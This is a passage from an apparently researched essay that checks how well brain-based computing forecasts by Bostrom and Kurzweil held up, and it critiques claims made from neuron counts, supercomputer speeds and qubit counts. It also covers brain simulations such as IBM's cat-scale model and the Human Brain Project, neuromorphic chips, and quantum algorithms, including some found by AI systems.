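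Bostrom proposed creating the software by copying the brain's learning rules and general layout, then letting the system learn from cameras, microphones and people, as a child does. His best evidence came from experiments on the cortex. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can take over another's function, each area probably didn't evolve its own complicated program, and neuroscientists might need to discover only a few general rules. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that this would take about fifteen years, until 2012.

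Kurzweil was less careful when he explained why earlier AI had failed. He wrote that computers in the 1970s had about as much computing power as an insect and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. He argued that the coming human-equivalent hardware would remove the cause of that failure. This assumes that only hardware was missing, which his own section on software gives reasons to doubt.

In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom clarified that he had only outlined "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that, all things considered, he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033. In another paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he wrote that how long the software would take was harder to analyse rigorously.

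### What the hardware cost

Both men predicted supercomputer speeds well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations per second by 2005, within Bostrom's range. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011, as Kurzweil had predicted in 2005, although his 1999 forecast of 2 × 10^16 by about 2010 was two or three years early. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, again within Bostrom's range.

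Kurzweil's $1,000 computer was late. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a May post on the blog Future and Cosmos, compared his forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and, at 11 trillion operations per second, was about a thousand times too slow. This exaggerates the miss, because an Apple desktop is poor value for pure arithmetic. At the prices AI Impacts collected in 2017, which are a better guide, $1,000 bought between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, while Kurzweil's formula gives 1.3 × 10^14 for that year. Even with the best of those prices and the fastest of AI Impacts' growth rates, $1,000 would not buy 10^16 FLOP/s until about 2027.

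How far off Kurzweil's forecast was depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1999 dollars. Its peak in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^14 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Kurzweil's lower brain estimate. By that measure, he was wrong by perhaps a decade or more. Nvidia also advertises about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second in very low-precision arithmetic for AI, a figure that includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. This is the fairer comparison, because Kurzweil had neural-network calculations in mind, and by this measure he was wrong by a few years. The price of computing kept falling, but the acceleration he had built into his formula didn't continue.

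### How people scored his predictions

Several people have tried to grade the many predictions about technology and society that Kurzweil's books tie to specific dates. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, though most rated only some of the statements. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a separate group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil's own counts were 102 correct out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong concluded that he was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

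In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 of the book's statements about 2019 on the same scale and judged about half of them plainly false. Forecasts about virtual reality were especially inaccurate.

The percentages depend on how the scorer divides the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one out of two, even though the correct half predicted only that most roads would stay the same. Several forecasts depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score. There is no good baseline, because nobody else published a comparable list in 1999.

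The totals are little help in judging the date for human-level AI, since they count it the same as a forecast about roads. A reader who looked through the 2019 forecasts in 2020 made a more useful remark. He thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Computers built from carbon nanotubes were still far off, for instance, while speech recognition and translation had become good in the preceding few years. If he is right, the hardware forecasts, which were closest to Kurzweil's price curve, were among his weaker ones.

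### Text instead of brain scans, and the 2029 date

Developers built capable AI by training large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then training them further on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Biology loosely inspired these networks, but developers did not copy their design from brain scans or a map of the cortex.

Kurzweil had come close to this idea. In the 2001 essay, he suggested training massively parallel neural networks, together with other methods, to understand language. He predicted that computers would be able to read and understand text by the second decade of the century, and could then read "all of the world's literature". He had the order wrong, because language models learned to understand text by reading it. He also ranked this route below reverse-engineering the brain, which he called the "most compelling scenario".

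Bostrom had dismissed backpropagation, the training method that ended up working, in which a step runs backwards through the network. He thought it was fine for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he doubted that real situations could supply the detailed feedback it needs. Training on text solved the feedback problem, because the next word in a document is the correct answer and no person has to provide it. Faster chips and better network designs solved much of the scaling problem. In 2012, which happened to be the year of his guess, a network trained by backpropagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that the method could scale.

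In late 2026, Kurzweil's 2029 date looks plausible for work done at a computer. AI systems converse fluently, write most kinds of software and do research-level mathematics. But his 2001 definition of human-level ability also included artistic talent, creativity, responding appropriately to emotion and "physically moving through the world", and robots are still far behind people at the last of these. AI could therefore match people at computer work by 2029 and still not meet his definition.

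Success in 2029 would also do little to support the price curve. A computer running at 10^16 operations per second, his lower estimate for the brain, would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Kurzweil knew that training a system could take far more work than using it. He described spending years teaching one research computer to recognize speech, after which anyone could download the result in seconds. But like Moravec, he based his dates on a machine that one person could afford, while the companies that built today's AI used more computing power than that.

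## Supercomputers and brain simulations reported as artificial brains

Kurzweil expected engineers to work out what each brain region does and write efficient programs that do the same. Other researchers instead simulated large numbers of neurons directly on supercomputers. They usually announced the number of neurons and named an animal with about as many, and journalists often turned this into a claim that the computer had the animal's brain, or even its intelligence.

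### IBM's cat-scale cortex

In November 2009, a team under Dharmendra Modha at IBM announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. They ran it on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, according to Modha (2009), and ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

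Each neuron in the model was a single point that added up incoming signals and fired when they were strong enough. Nobody had a wiring diagram of a cat's cortex, so the team connected the neurons according to statistics from mammalian brains. When they fed in a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo, activity spread from one group of neurons to the next much as it does in real brains. In other runs, the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping animal's brain does. Modha explained that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat" and that the model wasn't learning the logo.

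The trade magazine CRN ran the story as *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009), and Discover wrote that the simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha corrected every journalist who interviewed him, insisting that it was a cat-scale simulation and not a cat brain. But some of the exaggeration came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had a scientist on the team. Its release by Vu (2009), *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, used the phrase "near real-time", which CRN repeated.

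The Gordon Bell Prize rewards achievements in high-performance computing, and by that standard the team had earned it. They had spread the work over all those processors so evenly that the load varied by only 0.3%.

Memory determined how large a brain Modha's group could simulate. Between 2006 and 2009, the group fitted 52 billion synapses into 1 terabyte of memory, 461 billion into 8, almost 2 trillion into 32 and 8.61 trillion into 144, using between 16 and 20 bytes per synapse each time. Too little processing power slows a simulation down, but too little memory means it has to be smaller or keep regenerating its connections, as Izhikevich's did.

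Modha also forecast when a simulation the size of the human cortex would be possible. The Dawn model was about 4.5% of that size and ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine with a speed of 0.5 petaFLOP/s. A full-sized model in real time would need

(0.5 × 10^15) × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s

and about 3,200 terabytes of memory. Modha gave round figures of 10^18 FLOP/s and 4,000 terabytes, and expected a supercomputer to offer both in 2019. The first machine to sustain 10^18 FLOP/s in the public rankings, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, came in 2022. It was a decent hardware forecast, but the human-scale model it describes would have the same simple neurons and statistical wiring as the cat-scale one, and so no more reason to behave like a person than the other had to chase rats.

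### Markram's attack

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, led a rival project, Blue Brain, which also used an IBM supercomputer. Within days of the announcement, he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. In the full letter, which GitHub user jbenet (2012) later posted, Markram called the work "a hoax and a PR stunt". His main technical complaint was that the neurons were points, with no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that produce a neuron's electrical signals. He wrote that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion such points, and that his own group had run tens of millions as a benchmark before it bought its machine. He thought the result was "not even close to an ants brain in complexity".

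Markram was right that Modha's simulation was nowhere near a cat's brain, though Modha hadn't claimed that it was. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung noted that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how outsiders could tell that Markram wasn't doing the same. Seung granted that Blue Brain's neurons were much more faithful, since each had hundreds of interacting electrical compartments. But Markram had no well-defined test of whether his simulation was getting closer to a working brain, and without one, counting compartments measures progress no better than counting neurons.

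### The ten-year promise and the Human Brain Project

Four months before the letter, Markram had made a bolder claim than Modha ever did, telling the TED Global conference in Oxford that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years, as Fildes reported for the BBC in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. He added that if the project succeeded, a hologram would give a talk at TED. He told a writer for Scientific American that the simulated brain would "have a consciousness" and speak languages.

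By then, Blue Brain had simulated a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, using about one laptop's computing power per neuron, according to a 2009 blog post on The NESS. The average human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. That is 8.6 million times as many as Blue Brain simulated. If a laptop of the time managed 10^10 FLOP/s, simulating a human brain in the same detail would take almost 10^21 FLOP/s, about a thousand times Modha's figure.

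The speed needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation includes, and neuroscientists didn't know how much was necessary. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that the field lacked a theory of which part of the brain a model has to include in order to think. Markram thought it was the neuron, but it could be something smaller, such as the ion channel.

In 2013, the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two large research programmes meant to boost European industry. It was to receive €1 billion, and Markram said it would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. A year later, he and two other directors cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in February 2015 the project's board replaced the three directors with a larger group. The project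 spent €607 million and ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, as Scientific American recounted in *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

The money did pay for useful science. Researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and started a trial with 356 patients to test whether personal brain models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. They also made a detailed map of CA1, a region important for memory, that includes about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. In 2024, independent experts praised the brain atlases and simulation tools in particular, according to the *Independent expert report* from EBRAINS, the organization that continues the work. This research could have been done without promising a complete brain, but it might not have been funded. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the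 project, doubted that it would have got the money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

The Human Brain Project lacked data on how human neurons connect and a theory to tie its findings together, and a faster computer wouldn't have supplied either. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said of its results, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The project was also short of computing power. Europe had no machine that could sustain 10^18 FLOP/s until after the project ended, and a simulation as detailed as Blue Brain's would have needed far more.

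### Brain-inspired machines

Ordinary supercomputers simulate neurons inefficiently because they constantly move data between processors and memory. To avoid this, engineers have designed neuromorphic chips, whose circuits behave like neurons and send each other brief pulses, or spikes. These chips have mostly solved the problem of speed. Intel's Hala Point can run 1.15 billion neurons, close to the number in the cat-scale model, at 20 times the speed of a human brain. Intel compared the machine's capacity to that of an owl's brain but added that it was "not intended for neuroscience modeling".

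In December 2023, Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth, which it planned to switch on by April 2024. The Debrief, a technology news site, introduced it as a supercomputer that "will rival the human brain". The university's release, *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation*, bases the comparison on 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, supposedly about the rate in a human brain. It also puts the brain's processing at 10^18 mathematical operations per second, about 4,400 times more. Both figures could be right if handling one signal at a synapse took 4,400 arithmetic operations, but the university didn't explain the difference. The lower figure also implies little brain activity. Divided among the 100 trillion synapses in Moravec's memory estimate, it comes to about two signals per second at each synapse, compared with the 200 Kurzweil had assumed.

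Zhejiang University in China unveiled a larger neuromorphic machine, Darwin Monkey, in August 2025. It has 960 chips, supports more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. The city of Hangzhou's news site reported it under the headline *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025), and The Debrief wrote that it "Simulates Primate-Level Intelligence".

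The monkey is a macaque. A rhesus macaque's cortex has about 1.7 billion neurons, so Darwin Monkey has enough neurons to match it. But in most mammals, the cortex holds only 12 to 25% of the brain's neurons. Darwin Monkey also has only about 50 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 5,000 in IBM's cat-scale model.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Speed compared with a brain |
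|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM on Dawn, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | about 5,300 | 1/1,000 to 1/83 |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | about 260 | 1/1,542 |
| Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 | 20 times as fast |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | not reported |

Darwin Monkey's designers said it could simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques, as Jiang (2025) reported in *突破性进展!国际首台,研制成功*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily. But to demonstrate its intelligence, they used it to run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which could reason, write text and solve mathematical problems. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* mentions these abilities soon after comparing the machine with a macaque. Macaques don't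 have these abilities. The model got them from its training and would have had them on ordinary chips too.

IBM's simulation on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Livermore, shows why a machine's intelligence shouldn't be judged by its neuron count. *10^14*, by Wong, Preissl and colleagues, reports that the simulation had 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain. The team was testing a design for brain-inspired chips, and the simulation showed no sign of human intelligence.

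### Why a neuron count doesn't give behaviour

Even animals with the same number of neurons can behave very differently. A giraffe has as many neurons in its cortex as a rhesus monkey, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, so neuron count alone gave Zhejiang University no reason to name its machine after a monkey rather than a giraffe. A network's behaviour depends on which neurons connect and how strongly, how each cell responds to its inputs, and how experience changes all this.

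Artificial networks show how much the connection strengths alone matter. Before training, the small language model described earlier has a billion random parameters, takes 2 billion FLOP to process a token, and produces gibberish. Training changes the values of the parameters without adding any, and afterwards the model writes sensible text using the same 2 billion FLOP per token. Someone who knew only the model's size and speed couldn't tell whether it had been trained.

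Researchers who simulate brains have had no way to train their networks to behave like an animal, and no complete map of a mammal's neural connections to copy. Markram assumed that synapses form at random where the branches of neurons touch. Seung noted that researchers had already found exceptions to this rule and expected many more. Modha and Markram let the strengths of their synapses change with activity, but real brains also grow new connections and remove old ones, and scientists had much poorer models of those processes. Even a simulation with a perfect model of learning would need experience to learn from, such as a kitten gets from using its body for months.

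The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test of whether computing power was the obstacle, because any laptop can handle its roughly 300 neurons. Researchers had mapped the connections between them, yet when Seung wrote, nobody had come close to simulating the whole nervous system. The map didn't show which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it, and the neurons were hard to measure.

IEEE Spectrum pointed out in 2009 that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues came close with a model built from a nearly complete wiring diagram of the fly's brain, including estimates of which connections excite and which inhibit. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting cells, the signal reached the neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts. The model had less than a ten-thousandth as many neurons as IBM's cat-scale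 simulation, and it treated each neuron as a single point, a simplification Markram had ridiculed. So for this reflex at least, the wiring mattered more than the number of neurons or the detail in each. However, the model didn't learn, and a reflex is far simpler than most of what a cat does.

### LineShine and a thousandfold error

Brain comparisons are even less informative for supercomputers that don't simulate neurons. In June 2026, LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, and it was still first in November 2026. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it sustained 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the ranking's main test, in which computers solve a huge set of linear equations. A common estimate of the brain's computing power, from Carlsmith's report, is 10^15 FLOP/s. By that estimate, LineShine is as fast as

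(2.198 × 10^18) / 10^15 ≈ 2,200 human brains.

LineShine is a supercomputer built for scientific calculation, and its only abilities are those of the programs people run on it. If raw speed were enough for intelligence, LineShine would have more than enough, as would the four other ranked machines that sustain at least 10^18 FLOP/s.

The figure of 2,200 also depends heavily on the test. On one that resembles real scientific programs, where processors spend much of their time waiting for data, LineShine scored 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1% of its main score and equal to 22 brains. On a test that allows less precise arithmetic, like that used to train AI, it reached 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 7,900 brains. Tom's Hardware noted that it ranked only fourth on that test, because it lacks its rivals' specialized chips. The brain estimate matters as much. With the 10^18 FLOP/s in the DeepSouth release,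 LineShine's main score equals only two brains.

LineShine's speed would still be useful to someone building an AI system. If training ran as fast as the low-precision test, the machine could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. The result would also depend on the training data and methods.

Some reporters got LineShine's speed wrong, which would distort any comparison with a brain. On 24 June, Fortune (2026) correctly reported more than 2 quintillion (2 × 10^18) calculations per second. Six days later, a Scientific American headline gave the speed in quadrillions, a thousand times too low. At 2.2 quadrillion, LineShine would have matched about two human brains by Carlsmith's estimate, instead of 2,200. It would also have been slower than Tianhe-1A, the Chinese machine that led the ranking in November 2010.

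The magazine corrected the number on 10 July, so the headline of *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* now uses "quintillions". The corrected article's first sentence still calls LineShine the first Chinese supercomputer to top the ranking, although China's Tianhe-1A did so in 2010 and its Sunway TaihuLight was in first place as recently as 2017.

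## Qubit counts as a measure of future AI

The headline figure for a quantum computer is its number of qubits, and people have drawn even bolder conclusions from it than from operations per second. Doubling the number of processors in a supercomputer at best makes it about twice as fast, but adding one qubit to a quantum computer doubles the amount of information needed to describe its state, so a machine with a few hundred qubits can seem to have almost unlimited power.

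### What qubits hold and what a measurement returns

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit's state is a weighted combination of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination.

Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), each with its own amplitude, and n qubits have 2^n. Describing 53 qubits takes 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, numbers, and describing 300 would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. One operation can change all the amplitudes at once, which can look like doing 2^n calculations at the same time, but measuring n qubits returns only one n-bit reading, picked at random according to the amplitudes. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement can extract more than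 n bits from n qubits.

A quantum algorithm is useful only if measuring the qubits is likely to give the right answer. Amplitudes can be negative, so those that lead to wrong answers can cancel out while those that lead to the right one add up. To arrange this, the designer usually has to exploit some pattern in the problem. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson warns above every post on his blog, including *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), that quantum computers "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel".

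### Shor's algorithm and Grover's search

Peter Shor's algorithm of 1994 factors large numbers by using a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat. The pattern is six numbers long, and raising 2 to half that length gives 2^3 = 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long to find this way. A quantum computer can process all the powers in one combined state, in which the amplitudes that don't fit the pattern's length cancel out. An ordinary computer can then work out the length from the measurement. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take an ordinary supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours.

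Most searches have no such pattern. In August 2023, the physicist Michio Kaku used a mouse in a maze to explain quantum computers on CNN, saying that a quantum computer "instantly analyzes all possible trajectories simultaneously" (Hetzner, 2023, *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’*). A maze with 40 junctions, each with a choice of left or right, has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, routes. Forty qubits can hold all of them in one state, but measuring that state would return a random route.

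Lov Grover's search algorithm does better by raising the amplitude of the right route a little at each step. If the only way to learn about the maze is to test routes, no quantum method can improve on it by much. It needs about

(π/4) × √(2^40) ≈ 820,000 steps,

while an ordinary computer needs 550 billion tries on average. This is called a quadratic speed-up, because the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of routes. The saving is huge, but the work still doubles with every two extra junctions.

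Quantum steps are also slow. Suppose an ordinary machine tests a trillion routes per second and a quantum computer performs 10,000 steps per second. The ordinary machine would solve the 40-junction maze in about half a second, while the quantum computer would take 82 seconds. The quantum computer catches up only at about 55 junctions, when both take more than three hours. Spiropulu and Neven note that quadratic speed-ups appear only over long running times.

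A proof from November 2026 supports the view that large speed-ups usually need a pattern. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model from Anthropic to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about a huge set of random bits with drastically fewer look-ups than ordinary computers need. Any quantum algorithm that answers such a question must depend noticeably on at least one bit. An ordinary computer can look up that bit, then the next influential one, and so on until the answer is nearly certain. One computer scientist told his followers that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, but Aaronson pointed out that it doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose data are periodic and not random. There are also exceptions outside yes-or-no questions, such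 as a search problem on random data with an exponential quantum speed-up, which Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found in 2022.

A quantum advantage can also shrink when someone finds a better classical algorithm. Grover's search takes about 2^(n/2) steps to find out whether a logical formula with n variables can be true. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found a classical algorithm for formulas with clauses of fixed length that takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. For large enough n, this is fewer than Grover's search needs. This estimate leaves out a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the classical algorithm overtakes Grover's search only at 2^256 variables, so the result has no practical effect on this comparison. But "faster than any classical computer"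 still means faster than the classical methods found so far.

### Neven's law

In 2019, Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing lab, said that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a "doubly exponential" rate. Quanta's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* describes the experience behind the claim. In December 2018, Google's researchers could reproduce a calculation from their best quantum chip on a laptop. In January, they needed a powerful desktop computer to do the same for an improved chip. By February, they needed Google's server network and were running jobs on a million processors.

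Neven's claim combines two exponentials. Simulating n qubits on an ordinary computer takes up to 2^n numbers, and n was also supposed to grow exponentially, because lower error rates allowed engineers to build larger chips. If n doubles at regular intervals from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, this maximum rises from 4 to 16, 256 and 65,536. According to The Conversation, people would have had today's laptops by 1975 if ordinary computers had improved at such a rate.

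Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, found it hard to call the trend doubly exponential because ordinary chips and algorithms were improving too. Quanta also quoted Aaronson, who said that recent progress put the burden of argument on people who thought large quantum computers couldn't work. Because readers could take this as support for Neven's law, Aaronson wrote in *Quanta of Solace* that he was reluctant to fit any curve to numbers that hadn't yet exceeded about 50. The Conversation objected that Neven had only a handful of prototypes and at most about a year of data. It added that error correction might require so many backup qubits that a much larger machine would gain little power.

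Google's qubit counts have grown slowly since then. Its Sycamore chip used 53 qubits in 2019, and Willow, announced in December 2024, has 105. Doubling every year would have brought the count to about 1,700. Google made more progress on errors, which matter at least as much, so a qubit count is a poor measure even of quantum computing power. For example, IBM presented one chip with 1,121 qubits and another with 133 in December 2023, and the smaller one performed better because it made fewer errors.

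Neven's law also has little to do with intelligence. It describes how hard a quantum chip is to simulate, and a system can be hard to simulate without being intelligent, as with the electrons in a large molecule.

### What Google's comparisons measured

In October 2019, Google announced that Sycamore had completed in 200 seconds a task that would take the supercomputer Summit 10,000 years. The task was to apply a random sequence of operations to 53 qubits and read out the result, a million times. Each result is a string of 53 zeros and ones, and the operations make some strings more likely than others. An ordinary computer has to calculate how likely the strings are, while Sycamore produces the strings directly, though errors spoiled all but about 0.2% of its runs. Google chose the task because it is hard to simulate. Hardly anyone needs the results, although Aaronson has proposed using them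 as random numbers that a sceptic can check remotely.

The 10,000-year estimate also depended on how Google assumed Summit would do the calculation. IBM replied that Summit could finish in two and a half days if it stored the amplitudes on its disks. By 2022, Feng Pan and colleagues had done a comparable calculation in about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips. Sycamore was still faster, but the gap had shrunk by a factor of millions within three years.

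In 2024, Google repeated the comparison using Willow on a harder version of the same task. Willow took less than five minutes, and Google estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10^25 years. In 2025, Google used Willow for a more useful task, calculating how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. Spiropulu and Neven explain that such calculations can help to work out the structure of molecules from magnetic resonance data. Willow took about two hours, compared with an estimated three years for the supercomputer Frontier, a far smaller advantage than in 2024.

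### How quantum computing became linked to superintelligence

In his 1998 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom included "maybe quantum computing" in a note about the longer term, and he assumed that quantum effects play no important part in how the brain works. Some later writers have exaggerated what he wrote by tracing the link between quantum computing and AI to this paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel went further than Bostrom in 2013, listing quantum computing among the technologies he expected to bring about the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast and too radical to foresee.

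Kaku presented quantum computing as a rival to the AI of 2023. In the CNN interview, he dismissed chatbots as "glorified tape recorders" that rearrange text from the internet, and said the coming revolution was in quantum computers. He likened these to the brain because both process many things in parallel. The resemblance is weak, because each of the brain's billions of neurons can pass its result to others, while a quantum computer can't read out the separate branches of its state in this way. People are also poor at factoring large numbers, the task quantum computers should do best.

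Reviewers of Kaku's book *Quantum Supremacy* made similar complaints. Shaastra's *Quantum hyperbole* (2023) said the technology could change a great deal but that Kaku oversold it. Aaronson, in *Book Review* (2023), called the book "the worst book about quantum computing" he had ever encountered. Kaku was also wrong about chatbots, whose successors have since proved theorems they could not have copied from the internet.

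### The case for quantum help to AI

Spiropulu and Neven make a much better case. Neven runs Google's lab, and Spiropulu, a Caltech physicist, co-founded a quantum networking company. Both therefore have a stake in the field, but they are frank about the obstacles.

Spiropulu and Neven's most convincing argument is that quantum computers could produce better data for training ordinary AI models. Models of molecules learn from calculations that ordinary computers can't do accurately when electrons strongly affect one another. A quantum computer could do them more accurately because it follows the same physics as the molecule. Nuclear fusion engineers also need to know how the hot, dense fuel slows down fast particles. Experiments under those conditions last a billionth of a second or less, and Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.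 Quantum simulation could supply some of the missing data. This would improve AI in chemistry and physics, but there is no obvious reason it would help with law or programming.

Spiropulu and Neven also describe a quantum algorithm for training certain neural networks. Suppose a network has n weights and trains on n examples, making t passes through the data. Ordinary training takes about t × n² steps, while the quantum method takes about n + t × log n. If n is a trillion and t is ten, that is about 10^25 steps compared with 10^12. However, the quantum computer would need a memory that can supply all the data in one combined state. They call a large memory of this kind "still aspirational", and nobody knows how to build one that corrects its own errors at a reasonable cost.

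Getting the trained network out of the quantum computer would also be difficult. The amplitudes of 40 qubits can represent a trillion weights, but a measurement returns only 40 bits, so reading out even one bit per weight would take at least 25 billion runs. The developer could leave the network in the quantum computer and read out only its answers, but would then need a quantum computer every time someone used the model.

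One of their weaker arguments is that AI on ordinary hardware won't be able to factor large numbers efficiently, because people have failed to find a fast classical method for about fifty years. That failure is weaker evidence now that AI has found a faster algorithm for logical formulas. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the affected systems, so the announcement isn't evidence that factoring has become easy, but it is another reason not to rely on decades of human failure.

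Researchers have proposed quantum versions of most machine-learning methods. Spiropulu and Neven ask whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice and answer, "We don't know yet." They still predict that AI will have become quantum AI by its hundredth anniversary, which is 2056 counting from the Dartmouth workshop, because they expect the most advanced AI to eventually use the most powerful operations physics allows. That is plausible for tasks where those operations help, but engineers will keep using ordinary chips wherever those chips do the job more cheaply.

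### Whether the limits of computing rule out superintelligence

Some critics argue that quantum computers can't lead to superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence would come from ever more computing power, and object that quantum computers don't remove the basic limits on computing. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can. Neither can solve the problems that Alan Turing proved unsolvable, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Most researchers also doubt that quantum computers can quickly solve the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The critics add that quantum methods have only modestly improved learning by trial and error, because the learner still has to wait for its surroundings to respond, and that there is no good evidence that the mind depends on quantum effects.

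The limits are real, but they don't rule out superintelligence. People can't solve Turing's unsolvable problems either, and they are slow at the hard puzzles, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without exceeding those limits. If the argument worked, it would rule out superintelligence on ordinary computers too. The points about learning and the brain are sounder. They give good reason to doubt that general intelligence needs quantum hardware, but they don't show that such hardware would be useless to AI or weaken the argument about chemical data.

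### A quantum algorithm found by AI on ordinary chips

All the leading AI systems to date have been built on classical hardware, mainly graphics processors and Google's similar TPUs. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that in November 2026 Anthropic used unreleased models of one of these systems, Claude, to find a new quantum algorithm. The algorithm solves certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers use such problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

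Such algorithms are hard to find. Earlier in 2026, the researcher Daniel Simon claimed to have a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. In August, three other researchers proved that the algorithm couldn't work because it discarded information it needed, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

Claude's algorithm, like Shor's, exploits a pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that current standards use lattices whose special algebraic properties make encryption more efficient. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without those properties. For a structured lattice of degree n, the algorithm's number of steps grows roughly as n^(log n), far more slowly than 2^n. Two of the main standards use n = 256, for which n^(log n) is only 2^64.

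That figure is misleading because the number of operations also rises exponentially with the lattice's rank, the number of structured parts it has, as Aaronson noted in an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a report by the expert panel CIRG, breaking even the smallest versions of these standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Aaronson pointed out in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that researchers often manage to reduce the number of operations such algorithms need. Running an improved version would still require a large quantum computer, but Claude found the original algorithm without one.

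## Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

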